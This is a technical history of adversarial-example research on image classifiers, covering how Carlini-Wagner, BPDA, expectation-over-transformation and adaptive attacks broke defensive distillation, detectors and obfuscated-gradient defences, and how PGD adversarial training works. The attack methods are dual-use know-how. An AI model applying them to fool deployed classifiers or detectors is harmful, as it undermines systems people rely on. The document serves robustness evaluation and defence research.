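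Distillation need not have moved the boundary between the labels. Suppose a perturbation changes the ordinary network's label by lowering the gap between its logits from 5 to just below zero. If distillation had only multiplied the logits by 100, the same perturbation would lower the distilled network's gap from 500 to just below zero and change its label too. The logits would be 100 times more sensitive to each pixel. A real distilled network is not an exact scaled copy, but the example shows how gradients can vanish without any gain in robustness.

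The original results already showed signs of this. At T = 100, Papernot and colleagues found average gradients below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with only 8 images without distillation. They interpreted the difference as smoothness, but they computed in 32-bit precision, and values that small are close to the smallest that format can hold.

Zero gradients stopped L-BFGS, DeepFool and the version of JSMA that the defence's designers had used. JSMA as first published takes its gradients from the logits, because Papernot and McDaniel's team had found that the softmax produced extreme values and made the attack less accurate. But the team told Carlini and Wagner that it had switched to the softmax outputs when testing distilled networks. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax restores the gradients, and L-BFGS then no longer fails.

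### Failures with other causes

The logit version of JSMA also fails on distilled networks, although its gradients don't vanish. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to JSMA treating equal changes in any logit as equally important. Raising a very unlikely label's logit from −100 to −90 leaves its probability at practically zero, while lowering the top logit from 10 to 0 can change the result drastically. If brightening a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely label's by 15, JSMA may not change the pixel, even though doing so would help the attack. They argue that distillation magnifies this flaw by making the logits larger.

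Larger logits cannot be the full explanation, however. Multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies α and β by 100 for every pair of pixels, so JSMA would still pick the same pairs in the same order. Distillation must also change the logits relative to one another, perhaps by making the logits of unlikely labels vary more, but Carlini and Wagner did not measure this.

The fast gradient sign method, like L-BFGS, at first fails against defensive distillation because the gradients are zero. It still fails after the attacker divides the logits by the temperature T, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why.

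### A small repair to the attack

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, a short paper from July 2016, Carlini and Wagner showed that small changes to JSMA were enough to defeat the defense. They took the attack's gradients from the softmax outputs, so that changes to very unlikely labels counted for little, and first divided the logits by the temperature T, so that the gradients did not vanish. They also replaced the product −α × β with the difference α − β, which worked slightly better. This let them choose one pixel at a time without losing accuracy, so the search needed hundreds of times less computation.

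On MNIST networks distilled at T = 100, Carlini and Wagner's modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image by their count. It also worked at the other temperatures they tried between 1 and 100. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. The results show no sign of the protection that the original tests had reported, though they don't show that distillation makes a network weaker, because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

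An attack can fail because there is no adversarial example within the limit or because the attack cannot find the ones that exist. A low success rate does not show which is the case, so a failed attack is not evidence of safety. Carlini and Wagner therefore advised designers to work out why an attack fails and to look for an argument that attackers cannot adapt it. They pointed out that JSMA had never been shown to be optimal, so stopping it was weak evidence that the defence would stop other attacks. In 2019, *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* reported that attacks simpler and older than Carlini and Wagner's can also get past defensive distillation, and argued that the defence is inherently unable to stop targeted attacks.

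Papernot and McDaniel, who helped design the defence, acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could evade it. They wrote that it had destroyed the gradients some attacks needed, an effect known as gradient masking, rather than reducing the model's errors. Attackers could get around this by making adversarial examples on an undefended substitute model and transferring them to the defended one.

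Papernot and McDaniel's revised version of defensive distillation kept the temperature at 1 throughout and added a label for suspicious inputs. In tests on MNIST, it performed about as well against transferred examples as against direct attacks, which suggested that masking was no longer the main reason attacks failed. It correctly classified 97.28% of unaltered digits, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network. An optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's later work still succeeded at some settings, and they described their own evaluation of the defence as preliminary.

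## 2016 to 2017: The Carlini and Wagner attacks

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner repaired an attack to defeat one particular defence. A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they presented three new white-box attacks for testing any defence, one each for the L0, L2 and L∞ distances. They argued that existing attacks could break undefended networks but were not necessarily strong enough to show whether a defence worked.

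### Turning the label into a number

For a picture x and a chosen wrong label t, the attacks look for the perturbation δ that solves

- minimise distance(x, x + δ)
- subject to: the classifier labels x + δ as t, and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

Szegedy and colleagues had posed the same problem for the L2 distance. Because the condition on the label gives an optimiser no slope to follow, Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the classifier gives the label t. They then minimised

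distance(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

while keeping the pixel values valid. The constant c sets how much success counts relative to distance. In the L-BFGS attack, c multiplied the distance. Here it multiplies f, so its effect is reversed: a small c favours a small perturbation, and a large c favours reaching the target label.

Many different functions satisfy the condition on f. Carlini and Wagner compared seven of them on 1,000 random MNIST cases. These are the results for random target labels, using the method of keeping pixels valid that they eventually adopted:

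| What f measures | Average L2 distance | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 4.35 | 100% |
| Gap between the highest other probability and the target's | 3.22 | 44% |
| The same gap, smoothed | 3.47 | 44% |
| How far the target's probability is below 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| Gap between the highest other logit and the target's | 3.47 | 100% |
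| The same gap, smoothed | 3.53 | 100% |

The averages cover only successful attempts. The 3.22 in the second row is not the best result, because that function failed on more than half of the cases, presumably the harder ones. Among the four functions that always succeeded, the gap between logits needed the smallest changes. Cross-entropy, the usual choice in earlier attacks, needed changes 25% larger. The distances are about twice those in the paper's main evaluation, so they are useful only for ranking the functions.

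### Why logits work better

A single value of c has to balance distance against f throughout the search, which works only if f's slope stays roughly constant. For 1,000 test images from each of two datasets, Carlini and Wagner measured the target class's logit along a straight line from the image to its adversarial version. The logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat around the original image and steep near the boundary.

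If f has a tiny slope at the original image, the search needs a very large c to start moving. As it moves, the slope grows exponentially, and with the same c, distance has almost no effect on the search. For the cross-entropy function, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, which is more than 500,000 times larger.

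This explanation fits a loss computed for the correct label, whose slope is close to zero while the classifier is nearly certain of that label. But for a loss computed for the target label, *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* derives a slope of pₜ − 1 with respect to the target's logit, where pₜ is the target's probability. This slope is close to −1 while the target is improbable, so the attacker gets a strong signal from the start. That may be why the logarithm of the target's probability led to changes only 3% larger than the logit gap did. On an ordinary network, then, logits offer only a small advantage over the best function of the probabilities.

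The final function for the L2 attack is

f(x′) = max( max{zᵢ : i ≠ t} − zₜ , −κ )

where x′ is the altered picture and z are its logits. The inner part is the lead of the strongest other label over the target. With κ = 0, f falls until the target draws level and then stays at zero, so the search gains nothing by making the classifier more confident and can concentrate on reducing the distance. A positive κ makes the search continue until the target leads by κ. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 in their main tests and higher values to study transfer.

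### A worked example with two pixel values

Suppose a picture has two pixel values, and only one other label competes with the target. The other label leads by 1, and the gradient of that lead is (3, 4). If the classifier is linear, a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) changes the lead to 1 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂. With κ = 0, the attack minimises

δ₁² + δ₂² + c · max(1 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, 0)

While the other label leads, the minimum is where the slopes of the two terms cancel, so 2δ₁ + 3c = 0 and 2δ₂ + 4c = 0. This gives δ = (−1.5c, −2c), which leaves a lead of 1 − 12.5c.

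With c = 0.04, the perturbation is (−0.06, −0.08) and the other label still leads by 0.5, so the attack fails. With c = 0.08, the perturbation is (−0.12, −0.16), which has length 0.2, and the lead is zero. The gradient has length 5, so the distance to the boundary is 1/5, and the attack has found the shortest perturbation that reaches it.

The two labels are tied at that point. Carlini (2016) avoids ties in *l0_attack.py* by requiring the target label to lead by 0.01, which would lengthen the perturbation here to 0.202. A κ of 1 would lengthen it to 0.4, double its length at the tie.

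In this example, every c above 0.08 gives the same solution, because moving past the boundary adds distance without lowering f. But a program has to find that solution in steps. Suppose each step is 0.01 times the gradient of the whole expression. With c = 0.08, the first step has length 0.004. With c = 10, it has length 0.5 and lands two and a half times as far away as the boundary. Only the distance term acts there, so each step reduces the distance by 2% until the search crosses back over the boundary and jumps out again.

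With one straight boundary, the search at least passes close to the best point on its way back. A real network has curved boundaries in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a long first jump in the direction that lowers f fastest can take the search to a distant part of the boundary, and small steps from there may never reach the nearest part.

On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but with larger perturbations. They therefore used a modified binary search for the smallest c that works, trying a larger value after a failure and a smaller one after a success. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of the best distance for any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

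### Keeping the picture valid

Gradient descent can push a pixel value below 0 or above 1. L-BFGS has a version that handles such limits itself, but most optimisers do not, so Carlini and Wagner tried three ways to add the limits:

- Projected gradient descent moves any invalid value back to the nearest limit after each step. This can confuse optimisers that build on their previous steps, because the picture is no longer where the last step left it.
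- Clipped gradient descent lets the values go outside the limits but clips them before computing f. If a value has drifted to 1.3, f treats it as 1. A slight decrease makes no difference to f, so the gradient is zero and the value can get stuck.
- A change of variables makes invalid values impossible.

The attack uses the change of variables. It searches over a new number wᵢ for each pixel value and sets

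xᵢ + δᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh turns any number into a value between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, a w of 1 gives 0.88, and a w of 5 gives 0.99995. The optimiser can therefore change w freely without producing an invalid picture.

With the logit-gap function, the choice of method made little difference to the size of the perturbations. For random targets, the average distance was 3.47 with the tanh change of variables, 3.41 with projection and 4.11 with clipping. The main benefit of the change of variables is that it lets the attacker use any standard optimiser.

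### Searching, restarting and rounding

The complete L2 attack minimises

‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

over w. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a form of gradient descent that keeps running averages of past gradients and sets a separate step size for each variable. Ordinary gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took much longer. In the comparison of the seven functions, the program tried 20 values of c for each case and took 10,000 steps for each value, or 200,000 gradient computations in all. Most of this was unnecessary, because Adam came within 5% of its final result after 1,000 steps in 92% of runs.

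The attack needs a gradient at every step, though it is often wrongly said to ignore gradients. It does ignore the softmax, which keeps the gradient from vanishing when the classifier is very confident. Carlini's program for the L0 attack computes the gradient of the combined loss and minimises that loss with Adam. The program stops with an error message if the network's outputs look like probabilities instead of logits. In the instructions for *nn robust attacks*, Carlini (2016) likewise asks users to supply a network without its softmax.

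Gradient descent can also get stuck in a dip that is not the lowest one. To reduce this risk, the L2 attack starts from several random points around the original picture, none further away than the closest adversarial example found so far. In the first version of the paper, the extra starting points reduced the average distance by 12%. The attack may still miss the nearest adversarial example, so the distances it reports are upper limits on the smallest distance needed.

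The last step converts the result into an image that can be saved. The optimiser works with continuous values, so the attack multiplies each one by 255 and rounds it to a whole number. Rounding can undo a very small change. If the rounded image is no longer good enough, the program adjusts one pixel value at a time until it is. This repair never failed, and Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding. Most earlier work had ignored rounding, which rarely affects attacks that make larger changes.

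### Changing as few pixels as possible

Gradient descent cannot minimise the L0 distance directly, because this distance counts the changed pixels, and changing an already changed pixel slightly more or slightly less leaves the count the same. The count therefore has no useful slope for working out which pixels to restore.

Carlini and Wagner instead used the L2 attack to find pixels that did not need to change:

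1. Run the L2 attack with every pixel free to change.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the gradient of f with respect to that pixel. The size of the product estimates how much the change contributed.
3. Restore the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and freeze it.
4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution.
5. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, then keep the last adversarial example.

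Suppose one pixel changed by 0.3 and has a gradient of size 0.01, while another changed by 0.05 and has a gradient of size 2. Their estimated contributions are 0.003 and 0.1, so the attack freezes the first pixel, although it changed six times as much. Carlini and Wagner found that the simpler method of freezing the pixels with the smallest changes left 1.5 times as many changed pixels at the end.

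JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds them, so each choice relies on a guess about which pixels will be useful later. The new attack instead starts with a set of changed pixels that already fools the classifier and removes pixels from that set. Neither method guarantees the smallest possible set. To save time, Carlini's program can freeze several pixels per round if their estimated contributions are small.

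### Limiting the largest change

The L∞ distance causes a different problem because it depends only on the largest change. Suppose two pixel values have changed by 0.5 and 0.499. The distance term penalises only the 0.5, so a step of gradient descent reduces that change, while the f term can push the other above 0.5. The next step does the same with the two changes swapped. Carlini and Wagner found that the search soon got stuck alternating between two poor solutions.

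They replaced the L∞ distance with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + the sum over all pixel values of max(δᵢ − τ, 0)

Here δᵢ is the size of the change, and changes below the threshold τ add no penalty. With τ = 0.45, the two changes in the example add penalties of 0.05 and 0.049, so the optimiser reduces both at once.

The threshold τ starts at 1, which permits any valid picture. If the attack succeeds with every change below τ, the program multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the solution it just found. It stops when it can no longer keep every change below τ. Carlini and Wagner report an average of 0.013 for one collection, which takes about 41 reductions to reach.

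For the L0 and L∞ attacks, the program starts with a very small c and doubles it after each failure, instead of using the binary search.

### Tests on ordinary networks

Carlini and Wagner trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same designs that Papernot and colleagues had used for defensive distillation. The networks were 99.5% accurate on MNIST and 80% accurate on CIFAR-10. The best CIFAR-10 networks of the time reached 95%, but Carlini and Wagner kept the weaker design to compare their results with the original defence. For ImageNet they used Google's pre-trained Inception v3.

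Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 had labelled correctly. They reported separate results for a random wrong target label (the average case), the easiest target for each image (the best case) and the hardest (the worst case). ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so they estimated its best and worst cases from 100 randomly chosen targets.

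These are the average distances for random targets. Success was 100% unless the table gives another figure.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| New L0 attack (pixels) | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| JSMA, better of two versions (pixels) | 45 | 58 | 0% success |
| New L2 attack | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| New L∞ attack | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Iterative gradient sign (L∞) | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
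| Fast gradient sign (L∞) | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful if it produced the target label, however large the change. The 100% rates therefore mean little without the distances, since an attacker could substitute a real picture of the target class. Even with no limit on distance, the fast gradient sign method often failed at targeted attacks. For the hardest targets, it succeeded on none of the MNIST images and 1% of the CIFAR-10 images.

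DeepFool is untargeted, so the fair comparison is with the new attack's results for the easiest target. On MNIST, DeepFool's average L2 distance was 2.11, compared with 1.36 for the new attack. The relative gap was wider on CIFAR-10, at 0.85 and 0.17. Carlini and Wagner say their L0 and L2 attacks need two to ten times less distortion than the best earlier attacks. Most of their results support this, but the improvement over DeepFool on MNIST was less than twofold.

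The improvement for L∞ was much smaller. The paper's general claim that the new attacks always found smaller changes did not hold for the easiest CIFAR-10 targets, where iterative gradient sign needed a change of 0.0078 compared with 0.0092 for the new attack. Carlini and Wagner recorded JSMA as failing completely on ImageNet because they could not run it in its normal form. Its search through pairs of pixel values would have needed about 2³⁶ operations at each step.

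### How small were the changes?

If an L2 distance of 0.33 is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by 0.006, or about one and a half of the 255 steps in an image file. The same calculation for MNIST gives about 16 steps. Carlini and Wagner judged sample pictures themselves, without independent viewers. They saw a difference from the original in none of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures and almost none of the MNIST digits altered by the L2 attack, but they could see the L0 changes on the digits.

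On ImageNet, the average L∞ distance needed to produce some wrong label was about 0.004, or 1/255, which is one step in a pixel value. Changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, which turns 100 into 101, for example, was therefore typically enough. Both gradient sign methods matched the new attack in this untargeted test, so the new attack's advantage was in producing labels the attacker chose.

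Carlini and Wagner went further and wrote that flipping the lowest bits could change a classification to any desired label. Their averages do not support this for every image and target. Flipping the lowest bit changes a pixel value by one step, but a random target needed an average change of 0.006, or about one and a half steps, and the hardest targets needed 0.01, or about two and a half. The claim must hold for some combinations of image and target, and even changes of two or three steps are very hard to see.

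Larger images were also easier to attack, in that the L0 attack changed a smaller share of their pixels. On ImageNet, it changed 410 pixels on average for a random target, compared with 16 on MNIST. An Inception v3 input has 114 times as many pixels as an MNIST digit, so the share was about 0.5% on ImageNet and 2% on MNIST.

Carlini and Wagner also changed completely black and completely white images so that the classifier labelled them as each of the ten digits. When Papernot's team had done this to black images with JSMA, people could clearly recognise some of the target digits. With the new attacks, they could recognise none. The recognisable shapes had therefore come from how JSMA chose and changed pixels, and the network could label an image as a digit even when it looked nothing like one.

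This precision made the L2 and L∞ attacks typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, although no attack took more than a few minutes per image. That is fast enough for an attacker, but not for training a network on millions of fresh adversarial examples. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2* (2018) still described the L2 attack as the state of the art for finding small perturbations, but called it impractical for such training because it needed so many iterations.

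### Defensive distillation fails

Defensive distillation had stopped earlier attacks mainly by enlarging the logits until the gradients after the softmax rounded to zero. The new attacks use the logits directly, so their gradients do not round to zero. The search for c also corrects for the larger scale. If distillation made the lead in the worked example 100 times larger, the lead would start at 100 and its gradient would be (300, 400). The attack would succeed at c = 0.0008 instead of 0.08 and find the same perturbation, (−0.12, −0.16).

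Carlini and Wagner distilled their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at a temperature of 100, the setting that had given the best protection in the original tests. All three attacks succeeded on every image. For random targets, the average distances were:

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
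| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. This is fair for MNIST, where the L2 distance rose by 25%, but it understates the effect on CIFAR-10, where the L2 distance rose by 82% and the L∞ distance by 77%. Distillation made the attacker's task somewhat harder, but it did not make the network secure, since an L2 distance of 0.60 on a CIFAR-10 image is equivalent to changing every value by less than three steps out of 255.

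They also repeated the original temperature experiment on MNIST networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA again succeeded less often as the temperature rose. With the L2 attack, however, the average distance between the original images and their adversarial examples had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

The old L-BFGS attack no longer failed on distilled networks once Carlini and Wagner replaced its usual loss with their new f. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* later argued that an even smaller change was enough. In tests on a network distilled at a temperature of 30 to distinguish two MNIST digits, the targeted one-step gradient sign method got past the defence, while the untargeted version mostly failed. This is because, on a very confident network, the slope of the loss for the correct label approaches 0, while the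 slope of the loss for the target label approaches −1.

This is hard to reconcile with Carlini and Wagner's report that the fast gradient sign method failed on distilled networks even after they restored the gradients. The difference may be due to their use of ten digits and a higher temperature. The programs may also have computed the loss differently. If a program rounds the target's probability to zero, it cannot then take the logarithm, whereas a program that computes the loss directly from the logits keeps the slope of −1.

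Carlini's code for the attack he developed with Wagner has a setting for untargeted attacks. The later paper wrongly states that the attack has no untargeted version, and attributes its success to its being targeted. But f also uses the logits in the untargeted setting, so its gradient would not vanish on a confident network there either.

### Confident mistakes transfer better

The direct attack requires full access to the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence with adversarial examples made on an ordinary network, which transferred to the distilled one. They reasoned that any successful defence has to stop such transfer.

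An adversarial example that barely crosses one network's decision boundary may not cross another's. The attacker can raise κ to push the image further past the first boundary. At κ = 20, the target's logit must exceed every other logit by at least 20, so the first network assigns the target at least about 485 million times the probability of any other label. Szegedy and colleagues had improved transfer more crudely, by enlarging finished perturbations. With a higher κ, the attack instead searches for the smallest perturbation that produces the required confidence.

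For a baseline, Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary MNIST networks on different halves of the training data and tested whether adversarial examples made on one fooled the other. The success rate rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off at nearly 100%. Training the second network with defensive distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it. The success rate still reached 100%, but only at κ = 40.

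A higher κ also requires a larger perturbation, and the transfer results include success rates but not the corresponding distances. An attacker can raise κ only until the changes start to alter the digit itself. In tests of their revised defence, Papernot and McDaniel found that this began at an L2 distance of about 5 on MNIST. The direct attacks had an average distance of 2.9 even for the hardest targets on distilled networks.

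The transfer test also favoured the attacker because both networks classified the same kind of simple digits, and the attacker could train on data from the same collection as the defender. The result shows that hiding the distilled network's gradients is not enough to protect it. It does not show how well the method would work against a commercial system whose design and training data are secret, or whether a perturbation would survive being printed and photographed.

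Carlini and Wagner recommended that designers test a new defence both by attacking it directly with a strong method and by checking whether high-confidence examples from an undefended network transfer to it. The transfer test can reveal a weakness even if the defence blocks gradients completely, which matters because a direct attack can still fail for reasons unrelated to security. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) points out that the logit-based loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradients too. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* describes gradient-based attacks in general as fast but brittle.

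## 2017 to 2026: Failed defences and the measurement of robustness

Defensive distillation was meant to make a classifier label altered images correctly. After it and similar defences failed, several teams tried to detect altered images and leave them unlabelled, which looked easier.

### Ten detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on detecting altered images. Three used a second neural network to recognise altered images. Three used principal component analysis, which breaks images into patterns ranked by how much of the variation in the data they explain. Two compared the statistics of natural and altered images. The last two changed the classifier's computation, one by randomly switching off parts of the network and the other by blurring the image.

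Carlini and Wagner found that six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who used the L2 attack of 2016 without knowing about the detector. One detector, which monitored the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of images made with the fast gradient sign method or JSMA. Against the L2 attack, it caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

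An attacker who knew the detector could get past all ten. If the detector was a second network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into a single model with one extra label, "adversarial". The logit for that label was

(detector's score + 1) × (highest ordinary logit)

The detector's score is positive if it classifies the image as altered. If the highest logit is 8, the extra label gets 12 and wins when the detector's score is 0.5, but gets 4 and loses when the score is −0.5. The attack treats the merged model as an ordinary classifier and searches for an image on which the chosen wrong label wins. Such an image fools both the original classifier and the detector. One detector of this kind had caught 98% of the altered digits from an attacker who did not know about it. The attack on the merged model beat it every time, and the average L2 distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

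Some detectors relied on incidental features of the data. Handwritten digits in MNIST have a black border, which attacks usually alter slightly, and the principal component method mostly detected changes in those border pixels. On CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border, it did not distinguish natural images from altered ones. Another detector measured how typical an image's activations were in the network's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, the altered image scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

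The most successful detector ran the network many times, with different randomly chosen units switched off, and rejected images on which the answers varied. It caught 95% of altered CIFAR-10 images from an attacker who did not know about it. It also caught 60% of the images from the first attack designed against it, because the measure of disagreement used probabilities instead of logits. Carlini and Wagner then searched for a single perturbation that fooled many random versions of the network at once, which worked 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times as large, with an L2 distance of 1.1, but they still judged them invisible. They considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

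### Defences that hide the gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The designers of each had argued, but not proved, that it could withstand a white-box attack. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking built into their design, which the paper calls obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the perturbation limits that the designers had set.

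Some defences contain a step with no useful slope, which shatters the gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues got around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to get the classifier's output, but replaces the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a defence "cleans" a picture and returns something close to the original, the approximation can simply return the picture unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it usually still succeeds.

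Other defences add randomness, for example by resizing the picture by a random amount before classifying it. A gradient computed for one size may be useless for the next, but the attacker can average the gradients over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. The designers of the resizing defence had dismissed an attack over a large range of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried it out, and the classifier gave every image they attacked the wrong label they had chosen, even when they counted only images that fooled it ten times out of ten.

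The remaining kind of defence runs the picture through a long loop of computation. The gradient through a loop is a product of many factors, so it can become too small or too large to be much use to an optimiser. Fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty factors of 2 to about 10¹⁵. The attacker can replace the loop with an approximation, as above, or search only among pictures that the loop would leave unchanged.

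These are some of the results:

| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% |
| Best image-cleaning methods (ImageNet) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which uses a loop (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

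- A one-step attack beats one that takes many steps.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising the limit does not help the attacker.

A properly working white-box attack should show none of these signs. A white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has, and with no limit on the size of the change could turn the picture into a different one. The thermometer results already showed a transfer attack outperforming a white-box one. Images made on another network reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the designers' direct attack had left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues warn that this list of symptoms may not cover every case.

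### Training on the attacker's images

The two ICLR defences that did not hide their gradients were both forms of adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify attacked images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues had done this in 2014 with one-step attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a much stronger attack and stated the goal as a min-max problem:

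choose θ to minimise the average, over all images, of [ the maximum over permitted δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The trainer looks for weights that limit the harm done by the worst permitted perturbation, which the attacker looks for in the inner part of the problem. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted perturbation can fool the network on it, whatever method the attacker uses. But nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so training relies on an attack that approximates it.

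Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes the same small steps as the iterative gradient sign method but starts from a random picture within ε of the original and can start again from others. Despite the word "descent", the steps increase the loss. Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the limit ε is 8 and the step is 2. The random start might put the pixel at 103. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which the attack brings back to 108. This correction is the "projection" in the attack's name.

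To train on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues attacked each batch of images with seven such steps, then updated the weights on the altered images with their correct labels. The seven extra gradient computations per update mean that training takes roughly eight times as much computation. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. The network's robust accuracy, the share of test images it still labelled correctly under the strongest attack tried, was 45.8% at an L∞ limit of 8/255. That is low, but an ordinary network scores close to zero.

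Networks trained on one-step attacks with a large ε learned to handle the narrow range of images those attacks produce but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained on PGD sometimes assigned every image the same label. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a boundary that stays some distance from every image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the classes, so the network needs to be bigger.

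To test whether PGD comes close to finding the true maximum of the loss, Madry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers, so they conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack based on gradients. This is reasonable evidence, although every run could have missed a higher maximum. Athalye and colleagues later measured 47% accuracy under attack and could not invalidate the defence's original claim. They noted that training against L∞ perturbations gives only limited protection against perturbations measured in other ways.

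### Thirteen defences that had tested themselves

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it targets. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, hardly any defence papers tested against such attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The newer defences still failed, so missing tests were not the whole problem.

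They didn't. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them, though not always down to zero accuracy. They had picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the count is not a failure rate for defences in general. But they published every case they had selected, and in all but one the designers acknowledged that the attack worked. (The remaining designers did not reply.)

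One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, hides gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its slope at any one point is meaningless. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the abrupt changes by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the picture, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have done far better, because with k-winners-take-all the attack used in training was too weak to find the adversarial examples, and the network never learned to resist them.

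Another defence was a detector that added random noise to a picture and checked how much the gaps between logits shifted. It worked on existing attacks because each leaves a detectable sign. PGD makes the classifier unusually confident, while Carlini and Wagner's attack stops just past the boundary between classes, where a little noise undoes it. The designers reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues then altered pictures until their logits matched those of ordinary pictures from a different class. The detector caught 17% of these altered pictures, and none when the attack also averaged over the noise.

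A third defence was so random that it mislabelled unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the defence mislabelled it.

All the necessary techniques already existed, so Tramèr and colleagues blamed the way designers had used them. Many had copied an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without adapting it to their own defence. Complicated defences also led designers to build complicated attacks, with several competing terms to optimise, when a simple attack on the one component that mattered would have worked better. In 2020, before AI agents could write adaptive attacks themselves, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that such attacks cannot be automated.

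### Why a measured score is an upper bound

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, for an ordinary accuracy of 90%. One attack makes it mislabel 350 of those 900, which leaves 550, so its measured robust accuracy is 55%. A second attack succeeds on 120 images that the first one missed, which leaves 430 and lowers the measurement to 43%. The classifier didn't change between the two measurements, so 55% was an overestimate, and 43% may be one too, because a third attack might succeed on more images.

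Attacks can only move the score down, because a failed attack, as with defensive distillation, is no evidence that an image is safe.

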